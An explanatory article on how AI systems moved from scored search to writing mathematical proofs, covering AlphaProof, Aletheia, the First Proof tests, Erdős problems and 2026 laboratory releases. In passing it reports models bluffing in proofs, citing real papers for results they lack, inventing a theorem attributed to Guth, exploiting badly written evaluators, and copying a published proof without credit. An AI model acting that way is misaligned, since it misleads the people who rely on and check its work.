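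## How did AI move from scored constructions to proofs?

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, used a neural network trained to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is. Later systems mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and some use a second model to criticise them.

### AlphaProof's search for Lean proofs

People can write a Lean proof one step at a time. Lean shows the goals that remain, and the author enters an instruction, called a tactic, that either finishes a goal or replaces it with others. To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, for example, the author can start with a tactic that splits the goal into one for even *n* and one for odd *n*. In the even case, *n* is 2*k*, so *n*² + *n* is 2(2*k*² + *k*), and another tactic can confirm that this is even. The odd case works similarly, and the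 proof is complete when no goals remain.

There are usually many tactics to choose from, and each leads to different goals, so the possible proofs form a branching tree. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how close the remaining goals are to a finished proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces these estimates to AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go, which learned to estimate which side was winning an unfinished game. AlphaProof mostly searches the branches with the best estimates, while Lean carries out each tactic and rejects any that break the rules.

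When the search completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that worked and corrects its estimates for partial proofs. AlphaProof therefore learns a graded score for partial proofs, which nobody knew how to write for the cap set upper bound. A bad estimate wastes search time, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

This training only works if some attempts succeed, so the system needs problems at every level of difficulty. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, DeepMind started with about a million problems in ordinary language and had a model translate them into Lean, producing about 80 million statements for training. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof can generate many variants of it and train on those before returning to the original. Some variants are easy enough to solve, which gives the system successes to learn from.

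Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature*.

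Some later systems write a whole Lean proof at once. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a way to train such a model without a search tree. The model writes a group of proofs of the same statement, Lean checks each one, and training compares each proof's reward with the group's average. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, a rejected proof earns 0, and Lean accepts two of eight. The average is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted proofs a score of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58, so training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that statement.

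### Reasoning models and the 2025 Olympiad

Developers first trained reasoning models largely on problems with a checkable final answer, and rewarded the whole chain of reasoning if that answer was right. Unlike FunSearch's model, a reasoning model is given the problem it is working on and can abandon an approach halfway through.

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning, however. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a program that checks only the answer would reward the method. A proof may also have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this by training one model to grade proofs and using its grades to train another to write them. A further model checks whether the faults the grader reports are real. This gives a finished proof a graded score, but one based on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

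In July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, a gold-medal result. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, and they kept to the contest's time limits. Both solved five problems completely and failed on the sixth, for which OpenAI's model offered no answer. Sheryl Hsu, a member of OpenAI's team, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours, instead of the minutes previously allowed for such problems, gave surprisingly large gains.

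One objection was that OpenAI had arranged its own grading. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the Olympiad certified Google's score. The two scores matched, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain the achievement. A more serious objection was that Olympiad problems are unlike research. They have known solutions that take a few pages and need only standard school-level theorems, while a researcher may have to combine results from many specialised papers.

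In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested that difference at Google DeepMind. More thinking time improved the Gemini Deep Think reasoning model's results on both Olympiad problems and exercises for doctoral students, but it was much less accurate on the doctoral exercises. By January 2026, a newer version needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the earlier Olympiad results. Experts still found too many mistakes and invented facts in its longer arguments, so the team built a system around the model.

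### Aletheia's cycle of drafting and criticism

That system, Aletheia, has three parts, all using Gemini models. A generator drafts a proof, and a verifier checks it for errors. If the proof needs only small repairs, a reviser makes them and sends the proof back to the verifier. If the flaw is serious, the generator starts again. This continues until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

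Feng and colleagues observed that a model often missed a flaw while writing a proof but identified it when given only the finished text, without the earlier reasoning. They suggest that training encourages the model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. They did not establish which explanation is right.

The verifier also lets Aletheia give up. On the doctoral exercises, it returned answers to fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. Giving up is useful because checking a wrong proof can take a mathematician hours. Web search largely stopped Aletheia from inventing papers, but it still cited real papers for results they did not contain.

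Teams have since built larger versions of this cycle. Liu describes Danus, a system he helped develop, in which several agents share a record of verified facts and how those facts depend on each other. In about five days, Danus solved a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had not solved. Other teams combine the cycle with Lean. Aarhus University describes AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, as one of the latest systems to write formal proofs. The university also notes that the strongest formal and informal systems now typically run on general language models.

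### Does "search" still describe these methods?

| | What it tries | Feedback | What the feedback changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FunSearch | Short functions inside a fixed program | A numerical score | The pool of functions |
| AlphaProof | Sequences of Lean tactics | Lean's verdict and a learned estimate of progress | The choice of branch and the network's parameters |
| Reasoning model | Chains of reasoning in words | In training, whether the answer or proof is right | The model's parameters |
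| Aletheia | Whole proofs in words | Written criticism | The current draft |

AlphaProof literally searches a tree of possible steps. Liu groups it with AlphaEvolve because both search a narrow space that people have fixed in advance, with a program checking every candidate. He thinks the later language models are different in nature, though he says the line between clever search and intelligence is debatable.

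Aletheia searches only in the loose sense that a mathematician searches for a proof. It has no large pool of candidates and no score to increase. Its verifier's criticism can identify the step that fails, which is far more useful than a score of 0. But the verifier can approve a false proof, whereas FunSearch's evaluator could establish with certainty that a set of 512 vectors contained no line.

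### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand questions scattered across his papers and talks. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each as open or solved, and they became a popular test for AI. "Open" on this list meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

AI's first contribution was therefore to find overlooked solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. GPT-5 helped two mathematicians find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and noteworthy partial results for ten others. This saved people from working on questions already answered, but it was not evidence that the model could answer them itself.

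In January 2026, Harmonic's proof-writing system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls 728 the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and that had no known earlier solution. Liu considers it a minor problem that was solved with known methods. Another apparent success that month, problem 397, turned out to be almost identical to a question from a 2012 exam used to choose China's Olympiad team.

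Such announcements could not show how often AI failed. To find out, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 problems then marked open, and had mathematicians check what it produced:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly judge right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
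| Correct for the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

Aletheia's own verifier approved 137 answers with fundamental flaws. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Similar behaviour occurred in score-guided search when programs exploited a badly written evaluator, but here the loophole was in the wording of the problem.

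In five of the 13 useful answers, Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature. In four others, it wrote its own proof and people later found an earlier one. The team read its reasoning and saw no sign of copying, but could not rule out that the model had absorbed the idea in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". That leaves four answers that are apparently new, though *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five.

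Four new results from 700 problems is a success rate of about 0.6%, and the team's experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself. One did lead to a paper after people and AI generalised it. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of these problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of them, apparently without its authors realising.

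The cycle of drafting and criticism helped. When the team gave the same 13 problems to Deep Think alone, it solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. But the comparison favours Aletheia, because the team had chosen problems that Aletheia could solve.

Formal checking removes errors from proofs, but it doesn't settle how much a solution is worth. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a Lean proof-writing agent on 353 statements taken from Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements (2.5%) from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. Lean had checked every proof, but some of the statements were variants or parts of the original questions.

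### First Proof, round one

To avoid the problem of lost solutions, eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a test based on results they had proved but not published. On 5 February 2026 they released ten lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, each of which they had proved in at most five pages. Anyone could attempt the lemmas until the organisers released their proofs just over a week later.

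The organisers had tried public models themselves. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten lemmas, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. The results were unpublished, but a nearly identical proof of problem 9 turned out to exist already, and one organiser's website had carried a sketch for problem 1, which the models failed to complete.

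The laboratories did better with their own systems. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew its claim to problem 2. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as the likely successes. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) counts six successes for Google's system, on problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Together, the two laboratories' claims cover eight of the ten problems.

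OpenAI's total is hard to interpret because people helped the model. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems. The Stack reports that the staff did not keep clear records of their exchanges with the model. OpenAI said the process was not as clean as a properly controlled test.

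Aletheia's result is better evidence about what AI could do alone, because the team copied the problems into the system unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. The team also sent the answers to the organisers before the official proofs appeared. Aletheia gave no answer on four problems.

Its score of six still depended on people choosing the better of two runs for each problem. One run solved four problems and the other five. For problem 8, five of seven experts accepted the better proof, while two thought it left out too much detail. Google also found the experts itself, and some had ties to the company.

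Problem 7, which a 2023 book had listed as open, shows how hard these proofs were to check. It concerns the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. One of Aletheia's two proofs assumed that if a symmetry pairs up all the points of a space, this number must be even. That is true under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error as highly concealed and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty explaining precisely why the proof failed. All three experts accepted Aletheia's other proof.

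Mathematicians disagreed about whether the results were impressive. Daniel Litt had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions, which is about how many the organisers found. Scott Armstrong said that colleagues were in shock. Kevin Barreto, a student who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem, was somewhat disappointed.

### First Proof, round two

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They refused offers to test laboratories' unreleased models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Before the problems were chosen, several public models had worked on each for up to 30 minutes, and none had solved any of the ten. The selection therefore favoured problems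 that were hard for AI.

Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return proofs, with no help from people. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each proof and recommended one of four grades. They could ask for minor revisions only if they trusted another expert to fix any errors without a further check. Major revisions meant that the approach might work but needed substantial repair. The grades below are the editors' decisions, based on the referees' reports.

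| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two grades counted as passes. ProofCouncil passed six problems. A technical fault left it with no answer to another, which both other systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro solved. Technical faults also affected Momus, the only system that did not use GPT-5.5 Pro as its main model. In total, 17 of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

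These results also help show how much an elaborate system adds to a model. ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every problem it answered and passed two that ChatGPT failed, but it cost 27 times as much. The UCLA system passed the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the cost. Combining models well could therefore improve on a single model, but most of the ability came from the model itself.

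ProofCouncil had some impressive results. Problem 5 was whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its three authors took four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different proof that included a stronger intermediate result. On problem 3, both the human answer and ProofCouncil's were incomplete, but the referees judged part of ProofCouncil's to be new.

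Difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Problem 6's two authors reported four to five months of serious work, but ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Some of the authors' time went into a larger conjecture, though, while the AI was given the exact statement to prove. Problem 4 took the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

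Many of the failed proofs explained routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one, sometimes calling it standard. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's papers. The theorem was essentially the result it had to prove, and the paper did not contain it. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

Retrieval from the literature remained a problem even though the exact results were unpublished. Problem 2, written by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil's version reused some of his terminology and labels and followed his proof line by line in places, without citing the paper. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a person's paper for this. Such proofs could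 still pass here because the lowest grade for a correct proof was minor revisions, however bad its citations. The pass rate therefore measures correctness much better than originality.

First Proof's second round addressed the main complaints about the first. The organisers controlled the input, published the logs and costs, and counted the failures, so hidden human help cannot explain the passes. But the test covered only ten problems, each with a short proof that someone had already found. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Eric Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

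### OpenAI's ten results

Meanwhile, unreleased models were solving much better-known problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. On 1 August, the company released ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. It said nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade, though it later changed this wording.

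Several results set limits that no example can exceed. Besides the bounds on binary codes, the release includes new upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another result proves that certain methods of computing a matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant, need more steps than previously proved. This is a lower bound, but no single example can establish it because it has to cover every method of the given kind.

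Ehrhart's volume conjecture is the easiest to picture. In the plane, if a convex shape's balance point has whole-number coordinates and is the only such point in its interior, the shape's area is at most 4.5. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has exactly this area, and its balance point, (0, 0), is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. The conjecture gives the corresponding limit in every dimension.

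The remaining results include a group that lacks a property called soficity, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, and a new lower bound for Ramsey numbers with many colours. They also include work on two questions about quantum games and lattice problems, and on two conjectures about how many edges a network can have without containing a given pattern. Even the results that provide an example differ from the cap set record, because showing that an infinite group lacks soficity takes a proof.

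There is little reason to doubt the results. OpenAI published a Lean proof of each, and Quartz (2026) reports that none contained a "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts totalling 249 pages. The main objections were about originality and selection. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints from some mathematicians that two of the proofs, including the one about soficity, used recent ideas without proper credit.

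OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each on average. Some readers took the $2,000 to be per problem, but either amount is small compared with a mathematician's salary for the time such problems usually take. However, OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many other problems the model had tried. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out this omission and asked to see the prompts. OpenAI had published the model's account of its thinking, but not the prompts.

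Nobody could work out a success rate without the number of failures. If the model had tried only 20 problems, ten successes would have made it extraordinarily reliable, while ten from 2,000 would have been a rate of 0.5%, close to Aletheia's on the Erdős problems. Even the lower rate would have been a large advance, because the ten results were much more important than Aletheia's four. OpenAI gave the total number of attempts with its next large release, in October. Liu describes that release as 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems.

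### A test on problems that are still open

In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao listed four weaknesses in the evidence for AI's mathematical ability. Laboratories announced successes but not failures, and often left out the costs. It was unclear how much people had helped, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems. The second round of First Proof had addressed most of these weaknesses, but only for problems that people had already solved.

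Adamczewski and Bloom designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to meet these objections. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, without human help or internet access.

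GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), solved two of the 68 (3%). The other four models solved none. The budget was larger than the $200 average for OpenAI's ten results, so a low cost per success doesn't mean that a model will usually succeed at that price.

The score probably understates Astra's ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks some of the theorems it needs. The test was also unusually hard because it left out every problem that AI had already solved, including three that Bloom calls famous in their fields: the unit-distance conjecture and two from the August release. He describes those solutions as a "watershed moment". Astra solved two of the remaining 68 problems, so it could sometimes solve important open problems without help,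 but it failed on the great majority.

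## Has AI now solved problems that people found difficult?

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the largest body of evidence on this question. It contained 722 manuscripts by an internal model, sorted into 372 groups of results. Four days later, Leech and colleagues published these figures:

| | As of 10 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Groups of results | 372 |
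| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | Another 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

The model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or 6%. Including partial solutions, the total is 372, or about 9%.

Some of these figures have since changed. OpenAI added more Lean proofs during October, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* mentions three further results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. More corrections are likely among the results that have no Lean proof. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said some of these could have issues.

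Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that Lean code and written proof do not correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a mathematician who studies the manuscript may be reading a different argument from the one that Lean checked.

The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The average excludes failed attempts. If each of those cost as much as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 groups.

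OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. This suggests that people did little to steer the model. But OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much advice the other prompts contained.

Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, and even where people had made progress by looking for examples, the model sometimes used a different method. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound to five by finding 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours, and Jaan Parts later did the same with only 509.

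OpenAI's model raised the lower bound to six, with a Lean proof. It proved that any colouring with five colours would lead to another five-colouring whose regions are regular enough to measure, in a weak sense, and that no five-colouring with such regions exists. By an older theorem, some finite set of points must therefore need six colours, but the model did not have to find one. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had first assumed that the model searched for a larger set of points.

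### L = BPL: computing without coin tosses

Random choices make some problems easier for a computer. L = BPL is the statement that they do not let a computer with very little memory solve any additional problems. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a few counters and a few positions in the input. BPL is the class it can solve with the same amount of memory if it can also make random choices and has to be right only two-thirds of the time.

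Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions and 1,500 corridors, and we want to know whether the entrance connects to the exit. The obvious method marks each junction it reaches, which takes 1,000 bits of memory. A program that wanders at random needs only ten bits to record its current junction and 24 bits to count nine million steps. It takes at most about three million steps on average to visit every junction it can reach. So if it can reach the exit, it finds it within nine million steps with a probability of at least two-thirds.

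Computer scientists have known this method since 1979, but it was not until 2005 that Omer Reingold published one that used comparably little memory and no coin tosses. His method solved this problem but left the rest of BPL open.

In principle, a computer can avoid randomness by trying every sequence of coin tosses, but the sequences are far too long to store. Researchers tried to stretch a short random "seed" into a long sequence that looks random enough for the program, so the computer would only have to try every seed. Around 1990, Noam Nisan showed that seeds of about (log *n*)² bits are enough for an input of length *n*. For an input of a million characters, ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 bits, while L allows 20. In the 1990s, Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced the memory to about (log *n*)^1.5, or about 90 bits in this example. Researchers then made little further progress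 on the general problem for decades.

The difficulty was finding a proof, since few people doubted the statement. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that "a whole subcommunity" of computer scientists had concentrated on proving it.

OpenAI's proof came without a Lean version at first, but OpenAI had posted one by 15 October. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Gasarch and Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, explains why results of this kind are hard to formalise. People leave out obvious steps, such as showing that a simple calculation stays within the limits on time or memory. In Lean, the author has to prove these steps for an exact model of a computer, and those proofs can be harder to write than the clever part of the argument.

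### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The same question about the rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions) stayed open for another 56 years.

The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2, for example, has the whole-number solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. It also has fractional solutions, such as *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. A program that tries every pair of fractions in turn will eventually find a solution if there is one, but it will never stop if there isn't. Hilbert's question is whether some other method can always determine if an equation has a solution, and OpenAI's model produced a proof that no such method exists.

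The result for whole numbers doesn't immediately settle this, because allowing fractions changes which equations have solutions. For example, 2*x* = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

Mathematicians had hoped to connect the two questions with an equation that tests for whole numbers. The equation would contain *t* and some other unknowns, and for any given fraction *t*, it would have a solution in fractions exactly when *t* was a whole number. Adding a copy of this equation for each unknown would turn any question about whole numbers into a question about fractions. A method for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which Matiyasevich's theorem rules out.

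Leech and colleagues say the problem stayed open because nobody could find such a test. The new proof does not use one. It is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed either of those results, and an error in one could invalidate the whole proof. This result is therefore less certain than L = BPL.

### VP ≠ VNP: the permanent and the determinant

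For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger matrix, the permanent is the sum of all products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

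A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion of these products. The determinant's minus signs make a shortcut possible. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most of the entries into zeros and finish in a few thousand steps. This doesn't work for the permanent. With the best known method that uses only additions and multiplications, the work keeps doubling as the matrix grows, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026).

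In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method of this kind exists. His conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that a computer can build with fewer additions and multiplications than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰, and it includes the determinant. VNP is a larger class of sums, and the permanent is among its hardest members. The conjecture therefore means that no fixed power of *n* is enough for the permanent.

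A proof has to rule out every possible sequence of additions and multiplications, and for decades researchers could prove only weak limits. One approach is to ask how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix. Aaronson reports that the best lower bound had grown as *n*² and that OpenAI's October release raised this to *n*³. Valiant's conjecture requires a bound that grows faster than every power of *n*. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had already started Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that first aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and other advanced tools.

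On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which an internal Claude model had found. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and both have Lean versions.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry. Using a variant of a theory that Strassen developed, the proof divides the problem into two cases. One case uses an argument about rank, which was also the key measure in the cap set proof. The other uses diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list.

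The proof shows that computing the permanent requires at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This is the same as *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). This last exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number, but it grows very slowly. If the constant is 1, it reaches 2 when *n* is 256 and 3 only when *n* is about 134 million. The best known methods take around 2ⁿ steps, vastly more than the proof shows are necessary.

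Within days, OpenAI also proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication. The upper bound on its exponent had fallen to 2.25 in October, and the new result shows that 2.25 is the best possible for methods built from arithmetic operations. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch writes that he had expected either a further improvement or a wait long enough that he would suspect 2.25 was optimal, and that he had never considered the possibility of a proof.

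### Long open, with many attempts

AI has now solved problems that are difficult in the sense that they stayed open for a long time despite many attempts. L = BPL and VP ≠ VNP had each been open for more than four decades, and experts had built careers and research programmes around them. Experts had also spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the October release, and the Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. Obscurity can't explain why these problems stayed open, though it may explain why many of Aletheia's Erdős problems did.

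The day after the October release, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He has worked in the field for most of that time, so his assessment is informed.

People might soon have solved some of these problems themselves. One result shows that a simple kind of quantum circuit cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Researchers had been asking whether it could since 1999, and Aaronson says that many of his colleagues had been closing in on the answer.

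The model also answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer with access to the right table of answers could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. Most experts expected that it could not, but the model proved that it could. The proof doesn't give an efficient way to construct the table.

### The 3,600 problems without a result

The model produced no published result for about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, so a mathematician who gave it a similar open problem could expect it to fail about nine times out of ten, and to fall short of a full solution slightly more often. Although this success rate is low for a tool, it would be extraordinary for a mathematician, because no person has fully solved 234 open problems across so many fields.

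OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the problems, so it is hard to say much more about the 9%. A company could raise its success rate by choosing problems that looked within reach, or lower it by including ones that nobody expected to solve. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The difference probably has more to do with the problems than with the model.

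Some evidence suggests that not all the successes were on minor questions. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent solutions among the 500 problems ranked most important on a list of open problems. Even if the model tried all 500, it apparently solved 18% of them, twice its overall rate. This is only a rough guide, because AI systems, not mathematicians, ranked the problems.

A fairer test would use a list of problems that people outside the AI laboratories had fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems, graded by significance with advice from an editorial board of mathematicians. Bloom's list for *FrontierMath Erdős* is also independent of the laboratories, but it is unusually hard, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of it.

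The model may have needed more time to solve the unsolved problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion, took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average October result. These are different units, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes computation at millions of dollars. If OpenAI had spent as much on each of the 3,600 problems, it would surely have solved more of them.

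But this also means that the low average cost is misleading for the most famous problems. Two of the October results did not come from the standard procedure. One was a proof that a strip next to the edge of the region studied in the Riemann hypothesis contains no zeros, which Leech and colleagues infer took far more than three hours of computation. The other was a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. Anthropic's full proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have needed an expert's guidance, according to Quanta Magazine. The evidence doesn't show that the single prompt and few hours that were enough for hundreds of open problems were also enough for the best-known ones.

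### P versus NP

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. Five were still open at the time of the October release, which reported advances related to three of them but contained no full solution to any of the five. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions claims of significant progress on the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves.

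P versus NP is the most famous problem still open. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Häggström had called it the only worthy rival of the Riemann hypothesis. On 3 December 2026, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In that post, Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but even among 1,000 users, the number of possible groups has 264 digits. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them.

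AI has disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed since 1999. It states that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in late October with a slightly faster algorithm and a Lean proof. The gain is tiny at any practical size. With a million variables, ignoring constants, the new bound reduces the exponent by about 3%. The algorithm is still much too slow to show that P = NP.

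VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns methods that only add and multiply. An ordinary computer can also manipulate individual bits in any way, which may allow shortcuts. The two settings can differ greatly. For example, a computer can test whether a sequence of additions and multiplications always gives zero by trying random numbers, because a polynomial that is not identically zero rarely gives zero. But a logical formula may be true for only one setting among billions, which random guesses will almost certainly miss.

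Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every fast algorithm fails, and he says we don't understand computation well enough to do that. We can't even explain why neural networks are so powerful.

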